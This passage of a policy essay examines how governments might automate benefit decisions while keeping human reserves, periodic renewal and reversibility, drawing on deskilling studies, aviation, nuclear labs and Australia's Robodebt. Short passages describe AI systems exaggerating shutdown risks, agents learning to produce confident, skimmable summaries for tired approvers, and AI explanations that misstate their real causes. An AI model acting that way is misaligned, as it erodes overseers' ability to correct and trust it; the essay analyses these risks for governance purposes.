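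The agency's year 7 arrangement would have failed Green's test, because nobody could produce good evidence that officers with under seven minutes per claim catch mistakes. But a great deal of automation could pass. Green would accept decisions made mainly or entirely by algorithm where they need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and many simple benefit claims fit that description. The test protects claimants from bad systems, but a country could still use it to approve thousands of good ones, each on its merits, until few people knew how to do the work. To guard against gradual disempowerment, the agency would have to repeat its justification on a schedule and include what has changed since the baseline.

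Some oversight can also improve. Green mentions experiments in which people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Doing this at the benefits agency would take far longer than seven minutes a claim, which may be why managers would resist it.

### Lessons from administrative law

For over a century, legislatures have delegated power to bodies that know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) examines how American law handles this and asks which lessons apply to AI. The paper is a preliminary sketch about using AI to govern AI, for instance to propose risk thresholds, but much of it also applies to a benefits office that delegates decisions to AI.

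American law limits how Congress delegates power. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must explicitly grant any power over questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that for some matters, such as military use of autonomous AI, people may need to design the rules themselves or closely supervise AI that does. At the benefits agency, a limited delegation might let the AI recommend awards for one benefit for two years. Letting it decide awards would need a new law, so managers could not make the change as an upgrade. The American precedent is weaker than it sounds, though, because the Supreme Court has rarely struck down a law for lacking an intelligible principle since the 1930s.

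Courts also review decisions they don't fully understand. They check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than a justification made up afterwards. Caputo would ask the same of AI, and hopes that tools for inspecting a model's workings could eventually make its reasons easier to verify than a human official's. That is plausible, but when today's systems explain a decision fluently, the explanation may not reflect the actual cause. The last requirement is public participation. American agencies must publish many proposed rules and consider comments, which is useful because people affected by a decision often know things the agency doesn't.

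*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why these lessons might eventually stop applying. Delegation to central banks and regulators works because the legislature can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. If an AI became vastly more capable than the people supervising it, several checks that now operate separately would weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to understand what they oversee. Rost is writing about superintelligent systems, but a benefits agency could end up in a similar position on a smaller scale with an ordinary AI if it let go of everyone who understood the work.

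### Routine renewal and the burden of proof

Sceptics of periodic review can cite most of this record. Texas rarely closes an agency, and Congress renewed Section 702 three times in its first sixteen years. Frazier adds that legislators sometimes win over opponents by promising a later review, and the temporary law then quietly becomes permanent. The number of systems is also a problem, since reviewing Canada's 409 registered systems at Texas's rate of about 11 agencies a year would take 37 years.

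The usual reply is to reverse the burden of proof. The agency would have to show, by a fixed date and to somebody outside it, that the delegation is still justified, instead of critics having to show that the AI system is harmful. Silence or weak evidence would count against renewal. This would help with neglect, which is why most small handovers go unexamined. It would also make the agency, which has the data, pay for the evidence.

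But Section 702 already had a reversed burden formally, since the power would have ended if Congress had done nothing. Congress renewed it anyway because members feared being blamed for an attack after a lapse. A deadline puts pressure on the agency only if the legislature would be willing to let the power lapse. In year 5 that was possible, because the caseworkers could have kept working without the AI's recommendations. In year 9 a refusal to renew would stop payments to people who need them, and no minister would allow that, whatever the evidence. So the first reviews matter most, and what happens after a refusal has to be settled before the power is granted.

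A smaller penalty would be easier to use. Suppose the law requires that, if the agency fails to make its case, a fifth of new claims go back to caseworkers until it succeeds. That is 60,000 claims a year, or the work of about 120 people at the year 1 pace. The agency would have a reason to keep those people, and a minister could refuse renewal without stopping anyone's payments. The law would also need to require a separate vote on each major delegation, so that nobody could hide a renewal in a budget.

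In year 7, the director would have to explain to Parliament why twenty officers are enough. The evidence would include how many planted errors the officers catch and how long it would take to find 120 people who can decide a claim from a blank form.

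## Human capacity reserves

The 120 people could take back a fifth of the agency's claims only if somebody has kept them in practice. A human capacity reserve is a group kept able to do, check or teach a function without AI. A law creating one would name the function, set a minimum number of people and how often they must practise, and require regular tests. Neither a list of former caseworkers' phone numbers nor a team that always practises with the AI switched on would qualify.

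### Doing, judging and teaching

Doing the work, judging an AI's work and teaching newcomers are separate abilities. At the benefits agency, doing the work means deciding a claim from a blank form. Judging means noticing that a fluent, well-reasoned recommendation is wrong. Teaching requires knowing the work well enough to explain it and having easy cases for beginners to practise on. If the agency gives every simple claim to AI and keeps people for the hard ones, it may have excellent caseworkers for twenty years but no way to train new ones. The London School of Economics' *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, written by a group of its students, argues that the tasks AI takes over most easily are often the ones on which junior staff learn judgement.

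Deskilling is the loss of a skill somebody already had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from "never-skilling", in which a learner never forms the skill because AI does the work that would have taught it, and "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes. A reserve of experienced staff protects against deskilling for as long as they stay, but only teaching protects against never-skilling.

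A "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves or corrects an AI's output, may have none of the three abilities. The twenty officers of year 7 have not decided a claim from scratch for years, have little time to judge each recommendation, and teach nobody. They are not a reserve, even though they would satisfy many of the oversight policies Green criticises.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

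The most direct evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and those who find more of them prevent more cancers. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI that marks suspicious tissue on the screen, but they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

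The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups, and the groups differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American specialists, Zhou (2025) points out that the paper doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient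 hardly changed. Three months is also short enough that the season or a change in referrals could have affected the results.

If the AI did cause the fall, alternating between assisted and unassisted days may not be enough to keep a skill. After the doctors started using the AI, they still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without it, which is far more unaided practice than most reserves would get.

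A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
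|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI's help. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse without AI because they were still using it on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI entirely. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

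The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors early in their careers tend to improve with time, which could hide some deskilling. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, also found no decline, but it has the same problem.

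*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Worry about deskilling is much more common. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The fear is reasonable, but the survey can't show whether physicians have lost skills. The LSE students note that people often stay confident while a skill fades, so a government that wants to know whether its staff are losing skills would have to test them.

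### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with all the automation off, but most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft with a few lapses. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer, they had to work out from charts and radio beacons where they were and what came next, and only one got through the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant mistake. Six flew the wrong heading after the aborted landing.

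The researchers also made some instruments fail and switched off the system that would have warned of the fault. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but when the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 still slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

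The experiment had only sixteen volunteers, though an outside expert told Inside Science that this was reasonable for such expensive experiments. A bigger weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, so the experiment shows what they could not do, but it can't measure how much skill they had lost. But the pattern matches a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their control skills much better than their memory for procedures.

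Deciding a benefit claim depends almost entirely on the kind of skill that fades. A former caseworker will still know how to use the forms, but may forget to check whether a claimant's partner has a pension. American rules in 2014 reflected this difference for pilots, who could go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but lost the right to fly on instruments after six months. A reserve for office work should probably hold drills at the shorter interval and include unfamiliar problems in them.

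### Learners who use AI

Several experiments from 2026 randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, which makes cause and effect clearer than in the Polish study. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers fraction problems. Some had a chatbot for the first part, then lost it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, those who had used the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, against 77 per cent for those who never had it. People who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison was not randomised.

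*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior. The group with AI was not significantly faster than the group without it, and averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the other group. Anthropic, which published the research, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers would need that skill to supervise an AI that writes code.

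These experiments mostly concern never-skilling, and they tested people minutes after they had used the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss, and cites a 2024 experiment that found no later decline. Fifteen minutes of AI use might lead people to try slightly less hard for the next five minutes without making them worse at fractions a week later.

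In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their results with AI overstated how well they later did without it. An agency therefore can't judge its reserve of human skill by the quality of its everyday, AI-assisted work.

Nobody knows whether doctors who train with AI can work well without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped beginners find more adenomas. The trials did not show how well these beginners would perform without AI after training, which the paper identifies as the priority for future research. A hospital that keeps training doctors with AI while it waits for the answer could produce ten years of doctors who have never worked without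 it.

### How AI agents wear down their overseers

AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as machines improve but still have to handle the rare, difficult cases that most need practice.

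Agents make this worse because they produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them and keep asking for permission, so people start approving without looking. Someone who approves everything also stops doing the underlying task. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next agent produces more of them.

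This position paper reports no new experiment, and much of the evidence it relies on is short-term or self-reported. Its argument is plausible for deskilling but less certain for the feedback loop, which depends on how developers use the approvals.

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit a reserve. Staff would regularly do the task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and record their own decision before seeing the AI's. Supervisors would plant known errors, as in the test for passive officers, and missing one could lead to a break or retraining. Rotations and planted errors can be scheduled, so they don't rely on overseers noticing their own fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues admit that watching staff this closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against staff.

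### Airlines, the Navy and nuclear laboratories

Governments already pay people to practise skills that machines have mostly taken over. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on maintaining skills, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

Aviation has the strictest rules. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. This advice cost little. Later that year, prompted by a fatal 2009 crash near Buffalo, the agency issued a binding rule that airlines had to follow from 2019. It requires simulator training in flying arrivals and departures by hand, recovering from stalls, and coping with unreliable airspeed readings, which nearly all of Casner's pilots failed to handle. The agency estimated that the whole rule, which also covered other training, would cost roughly $270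 million to $350 million.

Airline pilots also take regular simulator checks and can lose the right to fly if they fail. But in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand, and lacked a good way to assess whether they could. So even a profession that tests its members regularly may not be testing the skill they are losing.

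In 2006, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. The course is only a few hours long, so it presumably costs little, though the Navy doesn't seem to have published a figure. Merchant navy officers had kept learning the method, so America still had people who could teach it.

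A few hours of classroom instruction in celestial navigation at age twenty are little evidence of what an officer can do ten years later. In 2018, after two fatal collisions, the Navy tested the ordinary seamanship of 164 junior officers who had already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge, and only 27 completed the test without raising concerns. The test didn't cover celestial navigation, but the results show that a qualification can be a poor guide to ability.

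The most expensive reserve preserves nuclear weapons expertise. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, and its laboratories have since relied on supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The research side of this work costs roughly $3 billion a year, most of it for purposes other than preserving skills. A much smaller programme, costing tens of millions a year, has designers and engineers practise the whole process of developing a weapon and pass on their knowledge to younger colleagues. Laboratory directors report every year on whether the weapons still work, and laboratories check each other's conclusions. But the laboratories can't run the most convincing test of the designers' skills, which would be to explode a device they had designed.

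In the 2000s, even this programme found that its staff no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank, which they needed to refurbish old warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records survived from the 1980s and that nearly everyone with the expertise had retired or left. Relearning the process cost tens of millions of dollars. The laboratories had preserved the prestigious skill of designing weapons but let a less prestigious manufacturing skill disappear. A benefits agency could easily do the same by keeping its lawyers and letting its caseworkers go.

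Offices that use AI are far behind these precedents. The LSE students found that public bodies put much effort into teaching staff to use AI, but few appear to monitor whether existing skills are decaying.

### Rebuilding an office of 1,000

Suppose an office needs 1,000 caseworkers, and each expert can train three people in two years. If the newly trained people then teach too, the number of experts quadruples every two-year cycle. A reserve of *R* people becomes *R* × 4ⁿ after *n* cycles.

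| Reserve | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 1,600 | | |
| 63 | 252 | 1,008 | | |
| 20 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 | |
| 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reserve of 100 people rebuilds the office in two cycles, and a reserve of 10 does so in four. With no reserve, the office never recovers by itself because there is nobody to teach new staff. This favours keeping a small reserve in many functions over a large one in a few, at least where the public can wait longer for the office to recover.

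An office often can't put its work on hold while it rebuilds its staff. With a reserve of 100 people, an office that decides claims has at most a tenth of the staff it needs for the first two years, and those people are also supposed to be teaching new staff. If they teach full-time, nobody decides any claims. The size of a reserve should therefore depend mainly on how much work it must do immediately, and secondarily on how fast the office needs to rebuild.

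The example also has new caseworkers teaching immediately, though most people can't teach a job they have only just learned. If they need two years of practice first, the reserve of 100 takes three cycles. The reserve of 10 takes six cycles, or twelve years, because it just misses the target in year 10 with 970 people. If instead a quarter of the staff leave in every cycle, each reserve needs one more cycle than in the table. The example also assumes that 900 people want the job, that somebody will pay them, and that mistakes don't multiply as each group teaches the next.

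Above all, it assumes that the reserve can do the work. The benefits agency's twenty officers appear to fit the third row of the table, where a reserve would take six years to produce 1,000 caseworkers. If they can no longer decide a claim from a blank form, they belong in the last row.

The 150 people the commission wanted to keep are a much better reserve. If each trained three people, they could restore the agency's original 600 caseworkers in a single training cycle. If each kept deciding 500 claims a year, together they would decide 75,000, a quarter of the total, and get all the practice they need. If each cost £50,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the reserve would cost £7.5 million a year, or £25 for each claim the agency receives.

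The law should require the reserve's experts to teach in quiet years as well. If ten of the reserve's 150 members retire each year, about seven experts could train the replacements. This maintains the reserve's size and tests whether the agency can still train new caseworkers. Each year the commission's outside team could have a sample of the reserve decide old claims without the AI's recommendation, and have a class of beginners decide easier ones. If too many failed, the agency would have to increase practice before automating anything else.

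### Is an inferior reserve worth keeping?

The hardest objection is that AI may become so much better than people that practising without it is wasteful or even harmful. A doctor who switches the AI off to stay in practice may miss a growth. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they didn't. At those rates, for every 100 practice colonoscopies, about eight patients would have adenomas that went unfound but that AI would have helped to find. Trials in ordinary clinics have shown smaller benefits or none, but the gap could widen as AI improves.

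Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to a related claim, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete: nobody has shown that AI is reliable enough for that, current rules require oversight anyway, and some failures are unavoidable when people want conflicting things from a system. The first reply gets weaker as AI improves. A reserve meant to last for decades needs a justification that would still hold if AI were much better than people at the task.

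Correcting individual decisions can't justify keeping a reserve of human experts. Suppose the AI gets one claim in 1,000 wrong and a caseworker gets 50 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 51 claims, and the AI will be right on about 50 of them. A caseworker who overrode the AI whenever they disagreed would reverse about 50 correct decisions to fix one error.

But the same caseworker could still detect a systematic failure. Suppose a software update makes the AI refuse everyone with an unusual kind of work contract, and 20 of the 1,000 people have one, all of them entitled to the benefit. The caseworker would approve about 19 of them, so disagreements with the AI would suddenly cluster in this group and somebody could investigate. People can therefore usefully audit a system that beats them on nearly every case, provided that they look for patterns and don't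 have the last word on each claim.

A reserve also matters when the choice is between an inferior service and none. If a cyberattack or a dispute with the vendor makes the AI unavailable, claimants will prefer a caseworker who makes mistakes to no payment at all. A second AI from another company would be a better backup for an ordinary breakdown, but a poor one if both systems had the same flaw or if Parliament no longer wanted AI to make these decisions.

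The case for keeping people able to do a job without AI is strongest for work that decides what people are owed or whom the state may use force against, such as courts, benefits, policing and the army. A society may want to hold a human judge responsible for rulings even if an AI is faster and more consistent. People also disagree about which rulings are better, because that depends partly on what the society values. The case is also strong for work that everything else depends on, such as restarting a power grid. It is weaker for routing parcels or translating product manuals, where a delay does little harm and another machine can take over. Spotting polyps falls somewhere in between, because the skill saves lives but hospitals could preserve much of it by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, at no risk to patients.

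Office staff can also practice making decisions without much harm to the public. If caseworkers record a decision before they see the AI's, the claimant can still receive the better of the two. The main cost is salaries, which a tax office can afford more easily than a company with competitors can.

Keeping a reserve of 150 caseworkers for emergencies makes it feasible for a minister to refuse renewal. Kulveit and colleagues consider the state's dependence on its citizens a protection, but a reserve does not restore that dependence, because the state still doesn't need the other 450 caseworkers.

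That choice becomes more limited as the work changes. After ten years, the agency may have rewritten its rules, files and software to suit the AI, with thousands of small adjustments to each award that no person could calculate in three hours. The reserve would then be practising an older, simpler version of the job, and the agency would have to keep that version usable.

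## Reversibility requirements for automated public functions

A minister who wants to take benefit decisions back from an AI needs caseworkers who remember the old rules. The agency also has to get its files out of the vendor's software and end the contract lawfully, and the minister has to accept slower payments for a while. A reversibility requirement would oblige the agency to show in advance that it could manage all of this.

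The agency has to state how long reversal would take and how much it would cost, because almost anything is reversible given thirty years and unlimited money. It should also state how much of the work people would do at first. An agency with a reserve of 150 caseworkers might promise that, within two weeks of a minister's order, they could decide 50,000 claims a year while spending a third of their time training new ones. It might also promise that people could decide all 300,000 claims a year within two years. At an illustrative salary of £50,000, the 450 extra caseworkers needed by then would cost £22.5 million a year.

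### Technical, organisational, legal and political parts

Reversibility requires the technical ability to disconnect the AI, export every claimant's file in a form people can open, and keep payments running. It also requires an organisation with trained staff and the managers, offices and procedures they need. Legally, the contract has to let the agency leave, and the law has to let people make the decisions. Politically, somebody with authority has to give the order and stick to it when the queues grow.

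Suppose the agency needs one month to move its files, six months to end the contract and two years to train staff. If it starts all three at once, returning the work to staff takes two years, and paying for a faster export saves no time. Even if an agency advertises an off switch, the delay may therefore come from something else, such as training.

Estimating a time for the political part makes little sense because a minister may never give the order. A minister is much less likely to give it if the other parts are in poor shape, since an expensive transition is easier to defend than months without payments.

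### Systems people can switch off but not give up

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), a forum post written to get comments on a draft paper, assumes that engineers know how to build even very powerful AI that shuts down when asked and doesn't resist. The post describes eight ways people could still lose their influence permanently.

The most relevant risk for a benefits agency is that shutting down its automated systems becomes too disruptive. Society comes to depend on automated organisations, and the old backups can't handle a more complex world. People who profit from the arrangement lobby to keep it, and may eventually value it for its own sake. A small number of people or AI systems could also exaggerate the risks of a shutdown so that nobody agrees to it.

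Competition could also make the off switch useless. If organisations that ever use it lose to those that never do, the people in charge keep a formal veto but don't use it. The organisations could all agree to switch off their systems together, but each would gain by keeping its own running while the others stopped. GideonF compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does worse because nobody can trust the others to cooperate.

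This argument is weaker for public functions that face no rivals, such as administering benefits, because one parliament can give every office the same order. Outside the armed forces and intelligence services, governments could mostly require reversibility without waiting for an international agreement.

The post also discusses laws that give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, perhaps protected by a constitution. Such laws are speculative, but a more ordinary law could have a similar effect. If parliament guaranteed every claimant a decision within an hour, only a machine could meet the deadline, and going back to caseworkers would be illegal until parliament changed the law.

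In a comment on the post, David Manheim objects that people can't lose control they never had. A majority of citizens in a democracy already can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, for reasons that have little to do with AI. This is a fair criticism of vague claims that "humanity" is in control. A reversibility requirement avoids most of the problem by naming a function, the official who can take it back, and how long that would take.

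### What a requirement would contain

Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to "benchmark reversibility capacity", meaning they should assess whether they could restore human decision-making if people started losing influence faster. They say this requires maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", presumably the meetings, hearings and procedures people use to make decisions together. A benefits agency would mostly need the expertise and knowledge, while a legislature would also need the procedures.

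A benchmark is useful only if the agency repeats it and compares the results with a fixed baseline. Each year, the agency could record how many claims people can decide in the first month without AI, and how much time and money a full return to human decisions would take. A law could then set limits on these figures and require five things of the agency.

The agency would need a tested fallback that works at a realistic volume. Twenty people who handle appeals well would be a poor fallback for 300,000 claims a year. Even with the reserve of 150 people deciding 50,000 claims a year while also teaching, a backlog of about 62,500 claims would build up in the first three months. The agency would have to decide beforehand whom to pay first and whether to give everyone else a provisional award.

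An agency that automates a public function would need an exit plan that names who orders the exit and who carries out each step. Its contract with the vendor has to match the plan by letting the agency leave and requiring the vendor to help it do so and to provide files in a format other software can read.

Caseworkers who take over also need records they can understand, and how much these must contain depends on the kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. Hand-coded rules are the easiest to trace, though thousands of them can interact in ways nobody can follow. If a language model recommends a refusal, the explanation it gives may not be the real reason, so the agency should also save the facts used, the legal rule applied and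 the software version.

The fallback needs its own budget. The AI will work well in most years, and in any of those years a manager can cut the fallback's funding if it comes out of general running costs.

Lastly, the agency would have to rehearse working without the AI. The reserve's practice claims are safe, but they don't test whether the payment system works without AI decisions. So perhaps once a year, one district should switch the AI off for a week, with emergency payments ready. Some claimants would wait longer, which is a real drawback, but the agency would discover a problem such as a missing password while it affected only one district's claims.

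### Exit rules for banks and a fallback principle for citizens

The European Union (2022) came close to this design in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms that use outside technology suppliers for important functions must be able to leave those suppliers without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or giving clients a worse service. They must write exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move their data.

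As a last resort, financial supervisors in the European Union may order a firm to suspend or end its use of a critical supplier, but they must allow enough time for the firm to carry out its exit plan. European authorities may also run crisis exercises across the financial sector. The European Central Bank has added guidance on cloud services for the banks it supervises (ECB (2025)). Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025) reports that this guidance stresses tested exit strategies and recommends regularly reassessing dependence on particular vendors.

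DORA is a good model for the contract, the plan and the tests, but it is mainly about dependence on suppliers. A bank that can move from one company's AI to another's has an exit, even if none of its staff could assess a loan without AI. To protect human control, a similar rule for public bodies would have to require that people be able to do a stated share of the work without AI.

One of the five principles in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a person who can fix problems. Under the Blueprint, agencies should test, staff, and maintain this human fallback for as long as the system is in use. If a person overturns a decision, the agency should correct it throughout the system and undo its earlier consequences. Agencies should also publish how long people wait when they ask for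 a human.

The Blueprint gives the example of Colorado, where people needed a smartphone to prove their identity before they could claim unemployment benefits. There was no easily available human alternative, so many people couldn't get the benefits. A fallback like the one the Blueprint describes would have helped them, but it might still have been far too small to run the whole service, since its main purpose was to help individuals whom the system had failed.

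The Blueprint was never binding on American agencies, and it is now on an archived website of the Biden administration, marked as historical material.

### How Australia withdrew Robodebt

Robodebt is a useful test of reversibility because the government stopped the scheme and then had to undo years of decisions. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the manual checks that came before the scheme. Each year, staff investigated about 20,000 high-risk cases in which a person's reported income didn't match tax records. They asked the person for an explanation or used legal powers to ask employers. They spread the annual income in the tax records evenly over the year only as a last resort.

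Robodebt made this last resort normal practice. An online system compared the averaged income with what people had reported for each fortnight, and the agency asked them to explain any difference. In most cases the agency no longer contacted employers. If people didn't reply, or gave incomplete information, it used the averages to calculate a debt.

Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so averaging income over the year could produce false debts. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the system would count A$13,000 as undeclared income during the time on benefits.

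The scheme began with a pilot in 2015, and full automation started in September 2016. It was unlawful from the beginning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the royal commission's finding that ministers approved a proposal in March 2015 that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles to it, though the social services department had advised that the averaging was unlawful.

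By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused the system to improve it. The pause showed that the system could be stopped, but the department later restarted it. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman's investigation. It made a similar finding against another official over the 2015 proposal, but said there was not enough admissible evidence for prosecutions.

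Legal pressure ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. In November the government said it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and eight days later a Federal Court order rejected averaging as proof of one woman's debt. A class action was also under way. In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The scheme had run for more than four years and, according to The Independent, affected more than 440,000 people.

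Stopping new debts was much easier than finding the old ones. The agency's computers had no marker showing which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to check every debt. They started with records in which nearly all the fortnightly earnings were identical, because real earnings are seldom that regular. Staff who had done income reviews before knew what to look for. By the end of February 2020 the agency had assessed 96 per cent of the debts, and by August it had counted 525,648 averaged debts, about 70 per cent of the scheme's total.

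Meanwhile the agency kept collecting each debt until someone had checked it. It said its system couldn't freeze one type of debt without freezing the person's other debts. Manthorpe thought it should have frozen them all anyway, since pausing a valid debt does much less harm than collecting an unlawful one. People with debts also couldn't get advance payments of their benefits, even in some cases where the agency had confirmed it had used averaging. Most refunds were complete by November 2020, a year after the announcement.

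According to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the royal commission estimated that the government spent A$971 million setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme, or A$565 million after savings. Putting it right cost much more. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the government settled the class action in 2020 by agreeing to repay more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation.

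The victims appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that later that year the government was still preparing a law to exempt the compensation from tax. Some of the harm was permanent, since the commission found that the scheme had caused at least three suicides.

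### Robodebt without caseworkers or records

If nobody had known how to recognise an averaged debt, the government could still have cancelled all the scheme's debts. By the Ombudsman's figures, it would have given up roughly 225,000 debts that didn't rely on averaging. That would have been expensive, and unfair to people who had repaid genuine debts. Without payment records, the agency couldn't have done even this, because it wouldn't have known whom to refund or how much. Records therefore mattered more than caseworkers for undoing Robodebt, although caseworkers made the remedy more accurate.

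Robodebt was also unusually easy to stop. It demanded money from people, so stopping it did not interrupt anyone's payments. An AI that awards benefits is much harder to withdraw, because people rely on it for their income.

Mistaken refusals would be harder to correct as well. Suppose the benefits agency discovers in year 9 that some of the 200,000 claims its AI refused over the past two years were valid. Paying all of them would probably be unacceptable, so someone would have to decide the claims again. At 500 claims a year, this would take one caseworker 400 years. The original 600 caseworkers could finish in eight months if they did nothing else, while the reserve of 150 would need two years and eight months. Without caseworkers or records, the agency would have to ask claimants to apply again and rely on another AI's decisions, which nobody could check.

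### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why a fallback may be a good investment even if the AI is likely to work well. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land. Development is hard to reverse, while preserving the land leaves open the option of developing it later. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry similarly showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

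Suppose dismissing all the caseworkers gains the agency £60 million if the AI proves sound, which is 80 per cent likely, and loses £100 million if it doesn't. Dismissing them now is worth £28 million on average (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100). Keeping them for two more years costs £10 million. If the agency will know by then whether the AI is sound, it can dismiss them only if it is, so waiting is worth £38 million on average (0.8 × 60 − 10). That is £10 million more than dismissing them now, even though the AI will probably prove sound.

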